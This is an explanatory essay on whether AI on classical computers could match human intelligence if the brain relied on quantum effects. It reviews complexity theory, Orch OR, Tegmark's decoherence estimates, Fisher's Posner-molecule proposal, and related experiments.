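# Could AI match human intelligence on classical computers if the brain relied on quantum effects?

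## The question and the steps of the argument

According to quantum mind theories, which are a minority view, quantum processes in the brain are essential to thought or consciousness. Today's leading AI models all run on classical computers, meaning ordinary computers whose memory is always in one definite state. If the brain exploited quantum states, it would have a resource these computers lack, and it is not obvious whether they could match human performance at reasoning, language, planning and other cognitive tasks without it.

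In the thread *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?* on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, the user ChrisHallquist asked whether any academics believed that human-level AI would need a quantum computer. He doubted it himself and had heard the idea only from interested amateurs who knew something about computing. One participant sent him to an overview of the quantum mind debate and cautioned that even if the brain does use quantum computing, an AI might avoid it through "some kind of algorithmic workaround". Such a workaround would be a classical method that matches the cognitive performance of a quantum mechanism, whether or not it copies the mechanism. The same participant guessed that most supporters of quantum mind theories would still expect AI to need quantum hardware. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on what quantum computers can do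 that classical ones cannot.

### Qubits, superposition and entanglement

Quantum mechanics describes matter at the scale of atoms and below. Its modern form goes back to a 1925 paper by Werner Heisenberg (Quantum Frontiers, *Quantum computing in the second quantum century*, 2025). Quantum computing applies the theory to information.

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the quantum unit of information, has a state given by two numbers, *a* and *b*, called amplitudes, with |*a*|² + |*b*|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |*a*|² and 1 with probability |*b*|². When both amplitudes are nonzero, the qubit is in a superposition. Quantum behaviour differs from ordinary randomness because amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative (in general they are complex numbers).

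For example, one standard quantum operation turns a 0 into a superposition with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2, and a 1 into a superposition with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. Applying it once to a 0 and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a fair coin toss. Applying it twice before measuring gives 0 every time, whereas tossing a fair coin a second time never makes the result certain. The two routes to the outcome 1 have amplitudes +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, while the two routes to the outcome 0 both have amplitude +1/2, which add up to 1. Physicists call this effect interference.

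A quantum algorithm has to make wrong answers cancel, and only some problems have a structure that allows this. In a talk covered by The New Atlantis (2009), the physicist Michael Nielsen warned against the description, common in popular accounts, of a quantum computer as a machine that is in many states at once. If that were true, he said, a conventional computcould simulate the machine directly and efficiently. A program that picks one state at random already imitates "many states" in the loose sense, but it has no way to make wrong answers cancel.

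Qubits are entangled when no list of their separate states describes the whole. For example, two qubits can have amplitude 1/√2 on the joint result 00 and 1/√2 on 11. Each qubit then gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the two results always match. Two coins secretly set to match would do the same, but when experimenters vary what they measure on each qubit, they find correlations that no secret setting of each coin could reproduce. Describing a general state of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes: four for two qubits, about a thousand for ten, and more than a billion for thirty. Quantum computation uses superposition and entanglement to process information.

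Decoherence is the loss of both through contact with the surroundings. Suppose a stray molecule hits the qubit between the two operations in the example above, and bounces off in one direction if the qubit is 0 and in another if it is 1. The surroundings now carry a record of the qubit's state, the two routes to the outcome 1 no longer cancel, and the final measurement is a coin toss again. In *THE TALK*, a blog post on quantum computing, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told a reader that interference can in principle appear in a system of any size if the system is isolated enough from its environment. A neuron is full of warm salt water, so a quantum system inside it is unlikely to be well isolated.

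### Speedup and the complexity classes

A quantum speedup is the reduction in steps that a quantum algorithm gives over the best classical algorithm for the same problem. Speedups vary enormously in size. A classical computer needs about 500,000 lookups on average to find one marked entry in an unsorted list of a million, while Grover's quantum search algorithm needs about 800. The speedup is much larger for splitting a large number into its prime factors. The number of steps Shor's quantum algorithm takes grows as a fixed power of the number of digits, while the number for the best known classical methods grows faster than any fixed power.

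Computer scientists therefore distinguish problems where the required computation grows polynomially, as a fixed power of the problem's size, from those where it grows exponentially, multiplying by a fixed factor with each unit of size added. At size 10 the two can be similar, since 10³ is 1,000 and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At size 100, 100³ is one million, while 2¹⁰⁰ is more than 10³⁰.

One participant in the LessWrong thread suggested that people should argue about how much computation AI needs, not whether the computation is classical or quantum. Another replied that nobody can state an amount of computation without specifying the kind of machine. Complexity classes are explicitly defined in terms of a kind of machine.

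- BPP contains the problems that a classical computer with random choices can solve in polynomial time, with a small chance of error. Testing whether a number is prime is one.
- BQP contains the problems that a quantum computer can solve under the same conditions. Factoring belongs here, and nobody has found a way to put it in BPP.
- NP contains the problems whose solutions a classical computer can check in polynomial time. Sudoku on ever larger grids is an example: checking a completed grid is quick, but nobody knows a method that quickly completes every grid.

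Everything in BPP is also in BQP, because a quantum computer can do whatever a classical computer that tosses coins can do. Large Sudoku is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that BQP contains no NP-complete problem (*Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?*). If they are right, a quantum brain could not quickly solve every puzzle whose answer it could recognise. No one has proved that BQP is larger than BPP, so the advantage of quantum computers at factoring is a well-supported conjecture.

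Noncomputable problems lie outside all these classes. No algorithm can solve them, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Quantum computers cannot solve it either. A classical computer with enough time can compute everything that a quantum computer can, so the two differ only in speed.

### Three claims about the brain

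People who say that "the brain is quantum" may mean that its chemistry is quantum, that it uses quantum states to compute faster, or that it does something noncomputable. These claims have very different consequences for AI.

The chemical claim is true, and nearly everybody accepts it. In *Comments on “Quantum Mind”*, Werbos starts from the point that describing molecules or chips at the lowest level takes quantum mechanics, then distinguishes "quantum devices" from "quantum systems". Engineers often use advanced quantum theory to build a component that they can treat as a simple box when designing the rest of the circuit. For example, transistors depend on quantum effects, but a computer with billions of them is still classical.

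The same reasoning applies to cells. In a LessWrong discussion of a related question, *Might whole brain emulation require quantum-level emulation?* (lukeprog, 2011), the user Manfred answered that ion pumps and neurotransmitter sensors run entirely on quantum mechanics, as chlorophyll does. But a modeller who knows what chlorophyll does can simulate a tree without mentioning quantum mechanics again. The same approach works for pumps and sensors if each can be modelled separately. Another user, paulfchristiano, said he had never seen a coherent description of a case where this was impossible. Such a case would seem to need superpositions across large or widely separated objects, which require very careful engineering and which, he said, nobody has witnessed in nature.

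A variant of the chemical claim concerns randomness. One participant in ChrisHallquist's thread noted that quantum tunnelling plays a part in processes such as the opening of ion channels, and wondered whether thought might need "true randomness" that a deterministic program cannot supply. The discussion that followed focused on pseudorandom generators, algorithms that stretch a short secret seed into a long string of random-looking bits. Whether any of them is secure is an open question, because a proof would also show that some problems in NP have no fast solution. If every problem in NP did have a fast solution, an opponent could in effect search through all the seeds and win every round of rock-paper-scissors against a player who relied on such a generator. This hardly matters for AI, because existing hardware can already provide everything the chemical claim would require. An ordinary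 computer can read random bits from electrical noise in a diode, and nobody in the thread could name a cognitive process that needs quantum noise rather than thermal noise.

The speedup claim says that the brain maintains superpositions or entanglement and computes faster because of them. Proposed mechanisms include Orch OR (Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's theory about protein tubes inside neurons) and the "Quantum Cognition" idea that Quantum Frontiers' *Wouldn’t you like to know what’s going on in my mind?* (2015) describes. If the claim is true, an AI would need a quantum computer, a classical method with results as good, or enough classical hardware to make up for the slowdown. The claim also has a milder form. One participant thought neurons might get speedups from quantum effects but did not think they use them to solve problems beyond polynomial-time classical computing.

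The noncomputability claim is the strongest. Penrose, its best-known defender, holds that human mathematical insight goes beyond any algorithm. If he is right, an AI could not catch up by switching to quantum hardware, because quantum computers run algorithms too. It would need a device that exploits physics nobody has yet worked out. One LessWrong participant called such a device a "quantum-gravitational hypercomputer".

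People often slide from one claim to another. Slashdot's *IonQ CEO Peter Chapman on How Quantum Computing Will Change the Future* quotes the head of a company that sells quantum computers. Chapman says that the brain is electrochemical and that today's computers cannot simulate the chemical interactions across the parts of a neuron, and he concludes that strong AI is likely quantum mechanical as well. But the difficulty of simulating chemistry doesn't show that neurons compute with quantum states, or that an intelligent machine has to simulate neurons. ChrisHallquist had earlier considered a more careful version of the argument. He wrote that if he had to make the case for quantum computing, he would cite the exponential growth of quantum chemistry models with the number of atoms, but he expected that acceptable approximations would be enough to emulate a brain.

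### The argument, step by step

Someone who concludes that classical AI cannot match human intelligence because the brain is quantum has to answer five questions in a particular way.

1. *What does the brain use?* It must sustain superposition or entanglement, or some stranger physical process, in a way that affects which neurons fire.
2. *What does the use buy?* The process must let the brain compute something faster than classical processes could, or something they could not compute at all.
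3. *Does the task need it?* Human-level performance at the task must depend on that gain.
4. *Can a classical method supply it?* The answer must be no, both for simulations of the brain's process and for unrelated algorithms that do the same job.
5. *At what cost?* If a classical method does exist, it must take more time, memory or energy than anyone could afford.

The conclusion requires the first three answers and either the fourth or the fifth. The three claims fail or weaken at different steps.

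| Question | Chemical claim | Speedup claim | Noncomputability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the brain use? | Ordinary chemistry | Sustained superposition or entanglement | Physics beyond any algorithm |
| What does the use buy? | No computational gain, so the argument ends | Fewer steps on some problems | Answers no algorithm can always give |
| Does the task need it? | Does not arise | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
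| Can a classical method supply it? | Does not arise | Yes, in principle | Not in full |
| At what cost? | Does not arise | From trivial to unaffordable | No amount is enough for the full ability |

The speedup claim therefore depends almost entirely on whether intelligence needs the quantum speedup and how much computation a classical computer would need to match it. In the LessWrong thread, one participant observed that classical computers can simulate quantum ones with an exponential slowdown, and another replied that an exponential slowdown basically means it can't be done. Both are right, since a simulation can be possible in principle and still take too long to run. The first participant added that most of the interesting things quantum computers do take a classical machine much less than exponential time, and gave factoring as an example. Some computations are much harder to simulate.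 In *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, Aaronson judges that simulating deep random circuits (long sequences of randomly chosen quantum operations) on about 100 qubits still seems pretty hopeless with any current classical method. A brain that ran computations like those would be out of reach of direct simulation, but a classical machine would need very little computation to match one that used quantum search on short lists.

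Quantum computing could help AI even if classical computers can reach human-level intelligence without it. When Google opened a quantum AI laboratory, Neven (2013) wrote in *Launching the Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab* that quantum computing may help solve some of the hardest problems in computer science, particularly in machine learning. Similarly, even if the brain does something noncomputable, AI may not need to do the same to match human performance. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program, but a person encounters a limited number of programs and sometimes gets them wrong. An algorithm could match that record without solving the general problem.

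### Copying the brain and matching its performance

Brain emulation means reproducing a brain's mechanisms in software. An emulator has to include every process that affects the result, including any quantum ones. In a 2011 discussion started by lukeprog, the user Davorak said that emulation on classical computers alone could be impractical if the brain uses quantum algorithms with a fundamental advantage, but gave this a low probability.

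An AI that only has to match human performance doesn't have to copy the brain. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person without copying anything in the brain. One LessWrong participant doubted that simulating cell chemistry could ever be an efficient way to use computing power to solve problems. A working emulation of a human brain on a classical computer would show that classical machines can reach human performance, but a failed one would leave the question open, because some other algorithm might still succeed.

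Another argument from the thread is meant to avoid quantum questions altogether. Its proposer argued that mapping a human brain and replacing each neuron with a chip that behaves the same way would produce a human-level AI on classical hardware. Others objected that the brain also depends on cells that are not neurons, which the proposer accepted as a detail. A more serious problem is that the thought experiment assumes each neuron has input and output behaviour that a chip can reproduce with a practical amount of computation. If neurons shared entangled states, as some quantum mind theorists suppose, the behaviour of one could not be specified apart from the others. The argument is sound if the speedup claim is false, but it cannot be used to show that the claim is false.

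### Intelligence and consciousness

Intelligence here means the ability to perform tasks such as solving problems, planning, writing and proving things, and consciousness means having experiences. Quantum mind theories are often about consciousness, and one participant in ChrisHallquist's thread noted that quantum processes could be necessary for consciousness but unimportant for intelligence in general.

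Spiropulu and Neven (2026) touch on both subjects in a single passage. They suggest that "Quantum AI" might ease classical machine learning's growing demand for data and computing power, which is a claim about performance. They then raise a possibility they consider more consequential, that only Quantum AI could realise consciousness and free will if quantum processes give rise to them, as they say some recent theories and data suggest. This second claim is about whether a machine could be conscious and have free will, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

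If a system is conscious only if it contains some quantum process Q, then a classical computer is not conscious. Concluding that the computer also cannot prove theorems or run a company requires a further premise, either that those tasks require consciousness or that Q does some computing that the tasks depend on. In *I don’t believe any of the various purely computational definitions of personhood*, for instance, a LessWrong contributor argues that a computer's states could in principle be "about" anything with the same structure, while states of mind have a meaning of their own. Even if this is true of a computer, the computer could still give the right answer every time.

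Even if consciousness affects behaviour, an algorithm might be able to produce the same behaviour. A defender may reply that the effect is plain, because people deliberate and report what they feel, and evolution would hardly have kept a process that uses so many resources if it had no effect on behaviour. But such an effect is a change in what a person does in given circumstances, so one can still ask whether an algorithm could produce that change and how much computation that would take. The defender then has to return to the speedup claim or the noncomputability claim and answer the same five questions. That people use consciousness for a task also does not show that every way of doing the task requires it.

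The philosopher David Pearce, who took part in the thread, illustrates the extra premise. He starts from the binding problem, which is how features that different neurons process, such as colour and shape, come together in one experienced object. He thinks the answer is quantum coherence across the brain, and he calls digital computers "insentient zombies". Another participant asked whether a successful classical emulation of the roundworm *C. elegans* would count against his view. Pearce said it would not, because he regards the worm as a zombie too and agrees that a classical model can capture it. So nothing the emulated worm did could count against his claim about consciousness. But Pearce also predicts that classical computers will never efficiently perform complex real-world tasks that require a solution to the binding problem. Because this prediction is about performance, a classical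 machine that did such tasks well and efficiently would refute it, whether or not the machine felt anything.

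## The quantum mechanisms proposed in the brain

A proposal for a quantum mechanism of thought must identify something in the brain that holds a quantum state, explain why the brain's warm, salty water doesn't destroy that state at once, and show how the state affects the firing of neurons. To support the speedup claim, it must also specify what computation the state performs. Existing proposals describe how the state is protected in much more detail than what it computes.

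### Protein shapes in microtubules

Microtubules are hollow cylinders about 24 nanometres across that help cells keep their shape. Their walls consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. The units of tubulin, called dimers, are about 8 nanometres long and can switch between shapes. In Orch OR (short for "orchestrated objective reduction"), the shape of a dimer carries information. A dimer could be in a superposition of two shapes, and many dimers together would act as a quantum computer.

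In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński link the shape of the tubulin dimer to an electron spread across a water-repelling pocket inside it, so that a quantum event in the pocket could switch the shape of the whole dimer. They note that anaesthetic gases act in similar pockets in various brain proteins, which they take as a hint that the pockets matter for consciousness.

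Penrose proposes that gravity ends the superposition. A mass in two places at once corresponds to two slightly different geometries of space-time, and he holds that such a combination is unstable. Its lifetime is roughly ħ/*E*, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *E* is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. Larger superpositions therefore collapse sooner. Hagan and colleagues give the example of a superposition of a billion tubulins, which would collapse after about half a second. It would involve about a thousand neurons if a tenth of the tubulin in each took part. The collapse would leave each tubulin dimer in a definite shape, which could then influence the ordinary working of the cell. Penrose also thinks the collapse supplies the noncomputable element he finds in human understanding.

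A quantum computer has to be isolated while it runs, but one inside a neuron would also have to exchange signals with the cell. The proposed solution is to alternate between isolation and signaling. A gel of actin, another structural protein, would enclose the microtubules during the quantum phase, then turn back to liquid so that they could exchange signals with the rest of the cell. Hagan and colleagues also suggest that error correction could run along helical paths around the microtubule while the computation runs along its length. It is far less clear which problem the tubulins would solve and by what sequence of operations.

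### The dispute over decoherence times

The best-known objection comes from the physicist Max Tegmark. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), he compared how long superpositions would survive in the brain with how long brain processes take. If a superposition vanishes long before a process has made much progress, the process is effectively classical.

Decoherence is much faster than friction, and Tegmark suspected that people who thought the brain could isolate large quantum states had overlooked the difference. His example was a tiny grain in water, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. Each water molecule that hits the grain takes away very little of its momentum, so friction takes many collisions to slow it, but the first collision destroys the superposition.

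He then applied this to a neuron in a superposition of firing and resting. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross a membrane roughly 10 nanometres thick, so in the superposition all of them would be in two places at once. A collision with any one of them reveals its position and ends the superposition. If *N* ions each suffer Λ collisions per second, the superposition lasts about 1/(*N*Λ) seconds. This comes to 10⁻²⁰ seconds for collisions with other ions or with water molecules, and the electric pull of nearby ions alone would destroy the superposition in 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Even in a hypothetical neuron that fired by moving a single ion, the superposition would last only about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

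For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a travelling disturbance in the tube's electrical polarisation, in a superposition of two positions. He assumed that the kink carried a charge of about a thousand electrons and that the positions were at least one tube diameter apart, and he counted only the influence of the nearest ion outside the tube. He estimated that the superposition would last 10⁻¹³ seconds. That is far shorter than the roughly 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds a kink needs to cross a short microtubule, or the hundredth of a second to a second that speech and thought take.

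Hagan and colleagues concede the point about neurons, since Orch OR does not use superpositions of firing and resting. Their complaint is that the microtubule calculation concerns a moving kink, whereas the theory is about the shapes of dimers. They start from Tegmark's formula,

τ ≈ 4πε₀*a*³√(*mkT*) / (*Nq*²*s*),

where τ is the decoherence time, *a* the distance to the disturbing ion, *m* its mass, *T* the temperature, *N* the number of elementary charges *q* in superposition, and *s* the distance between the two superposed positions (*k* and ε₀ are physical constants). They make three changes. They reduce *s* from 24 nanometres to about the size of an atomic nucleus, they treat tubulin as a pair of opposite charges whose fields partly cancel, and they allow for the way the surrounding water weakens electric forces. The result is 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, eight or nine orders of magnitude longer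 than Tegmark's.

Most of this gain comes from *s*, because the decoherence time is inversely proportional to *s* and the new value is about ten million times smaller than the old one. Hagan and colleagues take the new value from the gravitational calculation, in which the separation of atomic nuclei contributes the most energy. But decoherence depends on how far the electric charges move, and the same gravitational calculation rests on the assumption that a change of shape shifts the protein by about a tenth of the radius of half a dimer, or roughly 0.2 nanometres. That is about a hundred thousand times the size of a nucleus. With 0.2 nanometres for *s*, their own formula gives a decoherence time of a nanosecond at most.

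They also object that Tegmark's formula makes decoherence faster as the temperature falls, the opposite of what physicists observe. The formula does fail near absolute zero, but this behaviour comes from an assumption that favours quantum theories of mind. Tegmark assumed that the ion causing decoherence had the smallest uncertainty in position that quantum mechanics permits, and that minimum grows as the ion cools. A real ion at body temperature has a less certain position, which would make decoherence faster than he calculated.

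Hagan and colleagues suppose that the actin gel orders the surrounding water and keeps ions that could disturb a bundle of microtubules hundreds of nanometres away from it. This would extend the decoherence time from 10⁻⁴ seconds to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds, the range that matters for thought. They add that metabolic energy could counter decoherence, much as pumping energy into a laser keeps it coherent at room temperature. But a quantum computer has to preserve whatever superposition its calculation produces, which is much harder than maintaining one particular kind of state, as a laser does.

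In *Penrose-Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness is not biologically feasible* (2009), McKemmish, Reimers and colleagues concluded from existing experiments that tubulin lacks the properties the theory needs, including the ability to switch rapidly and coherently between shapes. If they are right, a longer decoherence time would not make the original version of Orch OR work, because tubulin would have no suitable pair of shapes to put in superposition.

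The dispute is still open. *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) takes no side on the brain, but argues that the number of rounds of interaction a quantum state can survive would be a more natural measure than the decoherence time both camps use. A decoherence time describes a superposition left to itself, while anything in a cell interacts with its surroundings repeatedly. Counting rounds doesn't remove the need for isolation, because a state destroyed by the first collision has survived no rounds.

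Tegmark also made an argument meant to cover undiscovered mechanisms. If conscious experience corresponds to patterns of firing neurons, any quantum system that communicates with those neurons will decohere too, however well protected it was before. This is a serious problem for a quantum state that must constantly communicate with neurons, but a less serious one for a process that runs in isolation and delivers a result at the end, because every quantum computer loses its superposition when someone reads out the answer.

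### Nuclear spins in Posner molecules

To address the problem of isolation, the physicist Matthew Fisher (2015) asked in *Quantum Cognition* which quantum states in the body could last longest. He settled on the spins of atomic nuclei. A nucleus with spin behaves like a tiny magnet and barely interacts with its surroundings. Nuclei with a spin of ½, the smallest nonzero value, are the best isolated because only magnetic fields disturb them, whereas nuclei with larger spins are also sensitive to electric fields. Among the common elements and ions of biochemistry, only hydrogen and phosphorus have a spin of ½, and Fisher chose phosphorus as his qubit.

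Phosphorus moves around the body in phosphate ions, where its spin stays coherent for about one second. A proton that attaches to the ion sets this limit. Calcium can displace the proton, and experiments with simulated body fluids have found evidence for a stable cluster of nine calcium ions and six phosphates, called a Posner molecule. Fisher thinks these clusters probably exist in real body fluids too, but that experiments still have to establish this.

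He estimates their coherence time from the magnetic fields of protons in nearby water, which would make the phosphorus spins turn about 10³ times a second. If the molecule were still, coherence would last about a millisecond. But it tumbles about 10¹¹ times a second, so the fields constantly change direction and their effects nearly average out. The small effect that remains gives a coherence time of about 10¹¹/(10³)² = 10⁵ seconds, or roughly a day.

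The route from these spins to neurons has several steps.

1. An enzyme splits pyrophosphate, an ion containing two phosphorus atoms, into two phosphates. Quantum interference blocks the reaction for most arrangements of the two spins, so the phosphates that emerge are mostly in one entangled state, in which the spins always give opposite results when measured along the same direction.
2. The phosphates combine with calcium into Posner molecules. If the two members of a pair end up in different molecules, those molecules are entangled.
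3. Neurons take the molecules in when they recycle the small sacs from which they release the neurotransmitter glutamate. The sacs turn acidic, which breaks the molecules up, and their phosphates form new Posner molecules inside the neuron.
4. Two Posner molecules inside a neuron meet, and their spins determine whether they can bind. If they bind, they stop rotating and soon break up.
5. This releases 18 calcium ions, which stimulate the neuron to release more glutamate and so make the next neuron more likely to fire.

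Suppose molecules A and B are in one neuron and their entangled partners A′ and B′ are in another. If A binds to B, the chance that A′ binds to B′ changes, so the activity of the two neurons becomes correlated. Fisher calls this an intricate story with many links. The third step looks particularly delicate, because the spins travel part of the way in free phosphates, which by his estimate protect them for only about a second.

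Later calculations have given much shorter entanglement lifetimes. Player and Hore (2018), in *Posner qubits*, derived an upper limit of 37 minutes for entanglement between Posner molecules under idealised conditions, and argued that the real lifetime was probably much shorter. Agarwal, Kattnig and colleagues (2023), in *The Biological Qubit*, simulated the molecule with a constantly changing, irregular shape instead of the symmetrical one Fisher had assumed. Entanglement between two molecules disappeared in less than a second. A smaller cluster, with six calcium ions and four phosphates, kept its spins entangled for hundreds of seconds in the same simulations, and the researchers suggested that it might replace the Posner molecule in Fisher's proposal. The loss of symmetry also matters for Fisher's rule about which molecules can bind, because that rule depends on the symmetrical shape.

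All the figures in the following table come from calculations. Nobody has measured any of them in a living brain.

| Quantum state | Main assumption | Estimated lifetime | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron both firing and resting | A million ions displaced by 10 nm | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ s | Tegmark |
| Kink in a microtubule | Positions at least 24 nm apart | 10⁻¹³ s | Tegmark |
| Two shapes of tubulin | Separation the size of a nucleus | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ s | Hagan and colleagues |
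| Bundle of microtubules | Actin gel keeps ions away | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ s | Hagan and colleagues |
| Phosphorus spin in free phosphate | Proton attached to the ion | About 1 s | Fisher |
| Phosphorus spins in a Posner molecule | Tumbling averages out magnetic fields | About 10⁵ s | Fisher |
| Entangled Posner molecules | Idealised body conditions | At most 37 minutes | Player and Hore |
| Entangled Posner molecules | Irregular, changing shape | Less than 1 s | Agarwal and colleagues |

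### What Posner molecules could compute

Fisher uses "quantum cognition" for any case in which nuclear spins and their entanglement can change how readily neurons fire and signal. A mechanism could meet this modest standard without computing anything. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) objects that the spins might alter some reaction rates in an otherwise classical network, but that this would hardly amount to quantum computing.

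*Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (Yunger Halpern and Crosson, 2017) instead assumes that Fisher's biochemistry is correct and translates each chemical step into an operation on qubits. The enzyme prepares entangled pairs, forming a molecule groups six qubits together, and the spins can rotate by limited angles. Binding acts as a yes-or-no measurement. When the molecules break up, their qubits can regroup in new combinations.

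The six spins of a Posner molecule have 2⁶ = 64 basic states. Each state has a value of 0, +1 or −1, depending on how it changes when the molecule rotates by a third of a circle. In this measurement, two molecules can bind only if their values add up to zero. Of the 64 states, 24 have the value 0, 20 have +1 and 20 have −1, so two unrelated molecules with random spins have a (24² + 2 × 20²)/64², or 33.6%, chance of binding. Yunger Halpern and Crosson found that the chance rises to 100% when the two molecules are maximally entangled. Entanglement could therefore greatly affect the chemistry, if the molecule has the symmetry that the three values depend on.

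They also studied how the molecules could store and communicate quantum information. Each molecule can use the three values to store one three-level unit of quantum information, in a code that can detect an error in any single spin. Binding can transfer part of a quantum state to a molecule that never interacted with the original molecule. This transfers the probabilities of the different outcomes but loses the relations between amplitudes that interference depends on.

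Nobody knows whether these operations are universal, meaning that they could be combined to carry out any quantum computation. Yunger Halpern and Crosson showed that Posner operations could efficiently prepare a large entangled state from which a universal computation could proceed by measuring qubits one at a time and choosing each measurement based on earlier results. This is striking because most quantum states are useless for this purpose. But they left open whether the molecules could make the required measurements, and parts of their analysis assume complete control over individual atoms and molecules, which they call impractical. In a neuron, molecules drift and meet by chance. Even if Fisher's chemistry is right, computation would still require some process that arranges these chance meetings into an algorithm.

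### Light in tryptophan networks and myelin

Other proposals rely on light. Tryptophan, one of the amino acids in proteins, absorbs ultraviolet light, and microtubules hold many tryptophans in a regular pattern. When one absorbs a photon, the energy can spread over several in a superposition. The group emits light faster than a single molecule would if the molecules' contributions add up, an effect called superradiance, and holds the energy longer if they cancel.

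*The physical basis of information flow in neural matter* (Pusuluk, 2026) describes a model of the eight tryptophans in one tubulin dimer. Strongly emitting states lost their energy within a few nanoseconds, while weakly emitting ones held it for tens of nanoseconds. In perfectly ordered structures of up to 100 tubulin rings, the longest-lived states lasted on the order of milliseconds. Adding the kind of disorder found in real proteins reduced the long-distance transfer of energy and correlations, though some protected states survived. These lifetimes are modelled, and storing energy for a long time is not the same as maintaining a superposition that a cell could use for calculation.

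*Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues, 2024) measured the fraction of absorbed ultraviolet photons that purified proteins re-emitted. Microtubules re-emitted a larger fraction than separate tubulin dimers, as expected if superradiance let the energy escape as light before it turned into heat. This is good evidence for a collective quantum effect that survives at room temperature. The experiment involved no neurons or cognitive task, and the result gives no sign that microtubules perform operations on qubits.

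*Сознание выходит из тени нейронов*, a Russian news article from Newsinfo.ru about quantum theories of consciousness, mentions two further findings. The physicist Jack Tuszyński reported coherence in microtubules for up to five nanoseconds, which is far longer than Tegmark's estimate for a kink but about a hundred thousand times shorter than the firing of a neuron. A group at the University of Central Florida saw microtubules re-emit light for hundreds of milliseconds or seconds. The article treats this as long enough for neural processing, but a material can trap energy and release it slowly without any superposition lasting that long, as glow-in-the-dark paint does.

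Newsinfo.ru also reports a 2024 study in *Physical Review E* suggesting that entanglement might arise in myelin, the fatty sheath around many nerve fibres. The study is a theoretical calculation of how molecular vibrations in the sheath could produce entangled pairs of photons. To affect thought, the photons would also have to reach something that responds to their entanglement, and that response would have to change how neurons fire.

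### Experiments with anaesthetics and isotopes

The most widely reported animal experiment tested whether microtubules play a part in anaesthesia. Khan and colleagues (2024, *eNeuro*) gave male rats either epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, or an injection without the drug, then exposed them to the anaesthetic isoflurane. Rats given epothilone B took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose their righting reflex, the ability to turn back onto their feet. The difference was 1.9 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind.

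The researchers connect the result with Orch OR, and Newsinfo.ru describes it as an important argument that microtubules help generate subjective experience. The result does suggest that microtubules influence how quickly isoflurane works. However, microtubules also carry material through neurons and help maintain their structure, so a drug that stabilises microtubules can alter a neuron's response in many classical ways. The experiment did not measure superposition or entanglement. Orch OR predicts that microtubules play a role in anaesthesia, but so do many theories that involve no quantum computation.

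Experiments with isotopes come closer to testing for a quantum effect. Isotopes of an element have almost the same chemistry but can differ in nuclear spin. *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2018) compared four isotopes of xenon, an anaesthetic gas. Xenon without nuclear spin made half of the mice lose their righting reflex at a concentration of about 70% of an atmosphere, while xenon with nuclear spin required about 100%. Mass probably doesn't explain the difference, because the two isotopes without spin differed in mass but were about equally potent.

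If the result holds up, nuclear spin changes how an anaesthetic affects an animal. That would be a quantum effect on brain function, but far short of quantum computation. Some chemical reactions pass through a stage with two unpaired electrons, and their rates depend on how the electrons' spins are aligned, which a nearby nuclear spin can influence. Such a reaction involving xenon could change the gas's potency without any nucleus storing or processing information.

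Lithium bears more directly on Fisher's theory. He suggested that lithium ions might replace the central calcium in a Posner molecule and disturb its phosphorus spins, which could help explain why lithium calms mania in people with bipolar disorder. If so, lithium's two stable isotopes should have different effects, because the spin of lithium-6 stays coherent in water for up to five minutes and that of lithium-7 for only about ten seconds. Fisher cites a 1986 study in which rats fed lithium-6 were more alert than normal and rats fed lithium-7 were less alert. The groups also differed in how they mothered their young. He called for other researchers to repeat the study.

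In a different test, Ettenberg and colleagues (2020), a group that included Fisher, made rats hyperactive with ketamine, a standard way of imitating mania in animals. Lithium-6 reduced the hyperactivity more than lithium-7 did. The direction of the effect may interest supporters of the theory, but lithium is a poor element for separating the effects of spin from those of mass. Lithium-7 is about 17% heavier than lithium-6, whereas the xenon isotopes differ by only a few per cent, so the two lithium isotopes may pass through cell membranes at different speeds.

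Fisher has also proposed a test for entanglement itself. An experimenter would make Posner molecules from entangled phosphates, divide the solution between two containers, and cause the bound molecules in each to break up. A dye that glows in the presence of calcium would show when this happened. If the flashes in the two containers matched more often than expected by chance, that would be evidence that entanglement can control the chemistry. The experiment would not show whether the same thing happens in neurons.

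### The MRI signals

Kerskens and López Pérez (2022), in *Experimental indications of non-classical brain functions*, looked for signs of entanglement in living people. They adapted an argument from proposed tests of quantum gravity, which says that an unknown system cannot be classical if it can entangle two known quantum systems that interact only through it. The known systems were the nuclear spins of hydrogen in the brain's water, and the unknown one was some process in the brain. They set an MRI scanner to suppress the ordinary signal and detect signals that depend on the joint state of several spins.

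The researchers saw bursts of signal in their volunteers that occurred in step with the heartbeat and resembled an electrical brain response that follows each beat. The bursts faded in participants who fell asleep. The researchers interpreted the pattern as entanglement caused by some non-classical brain function, and suggested a connection with consciousness.

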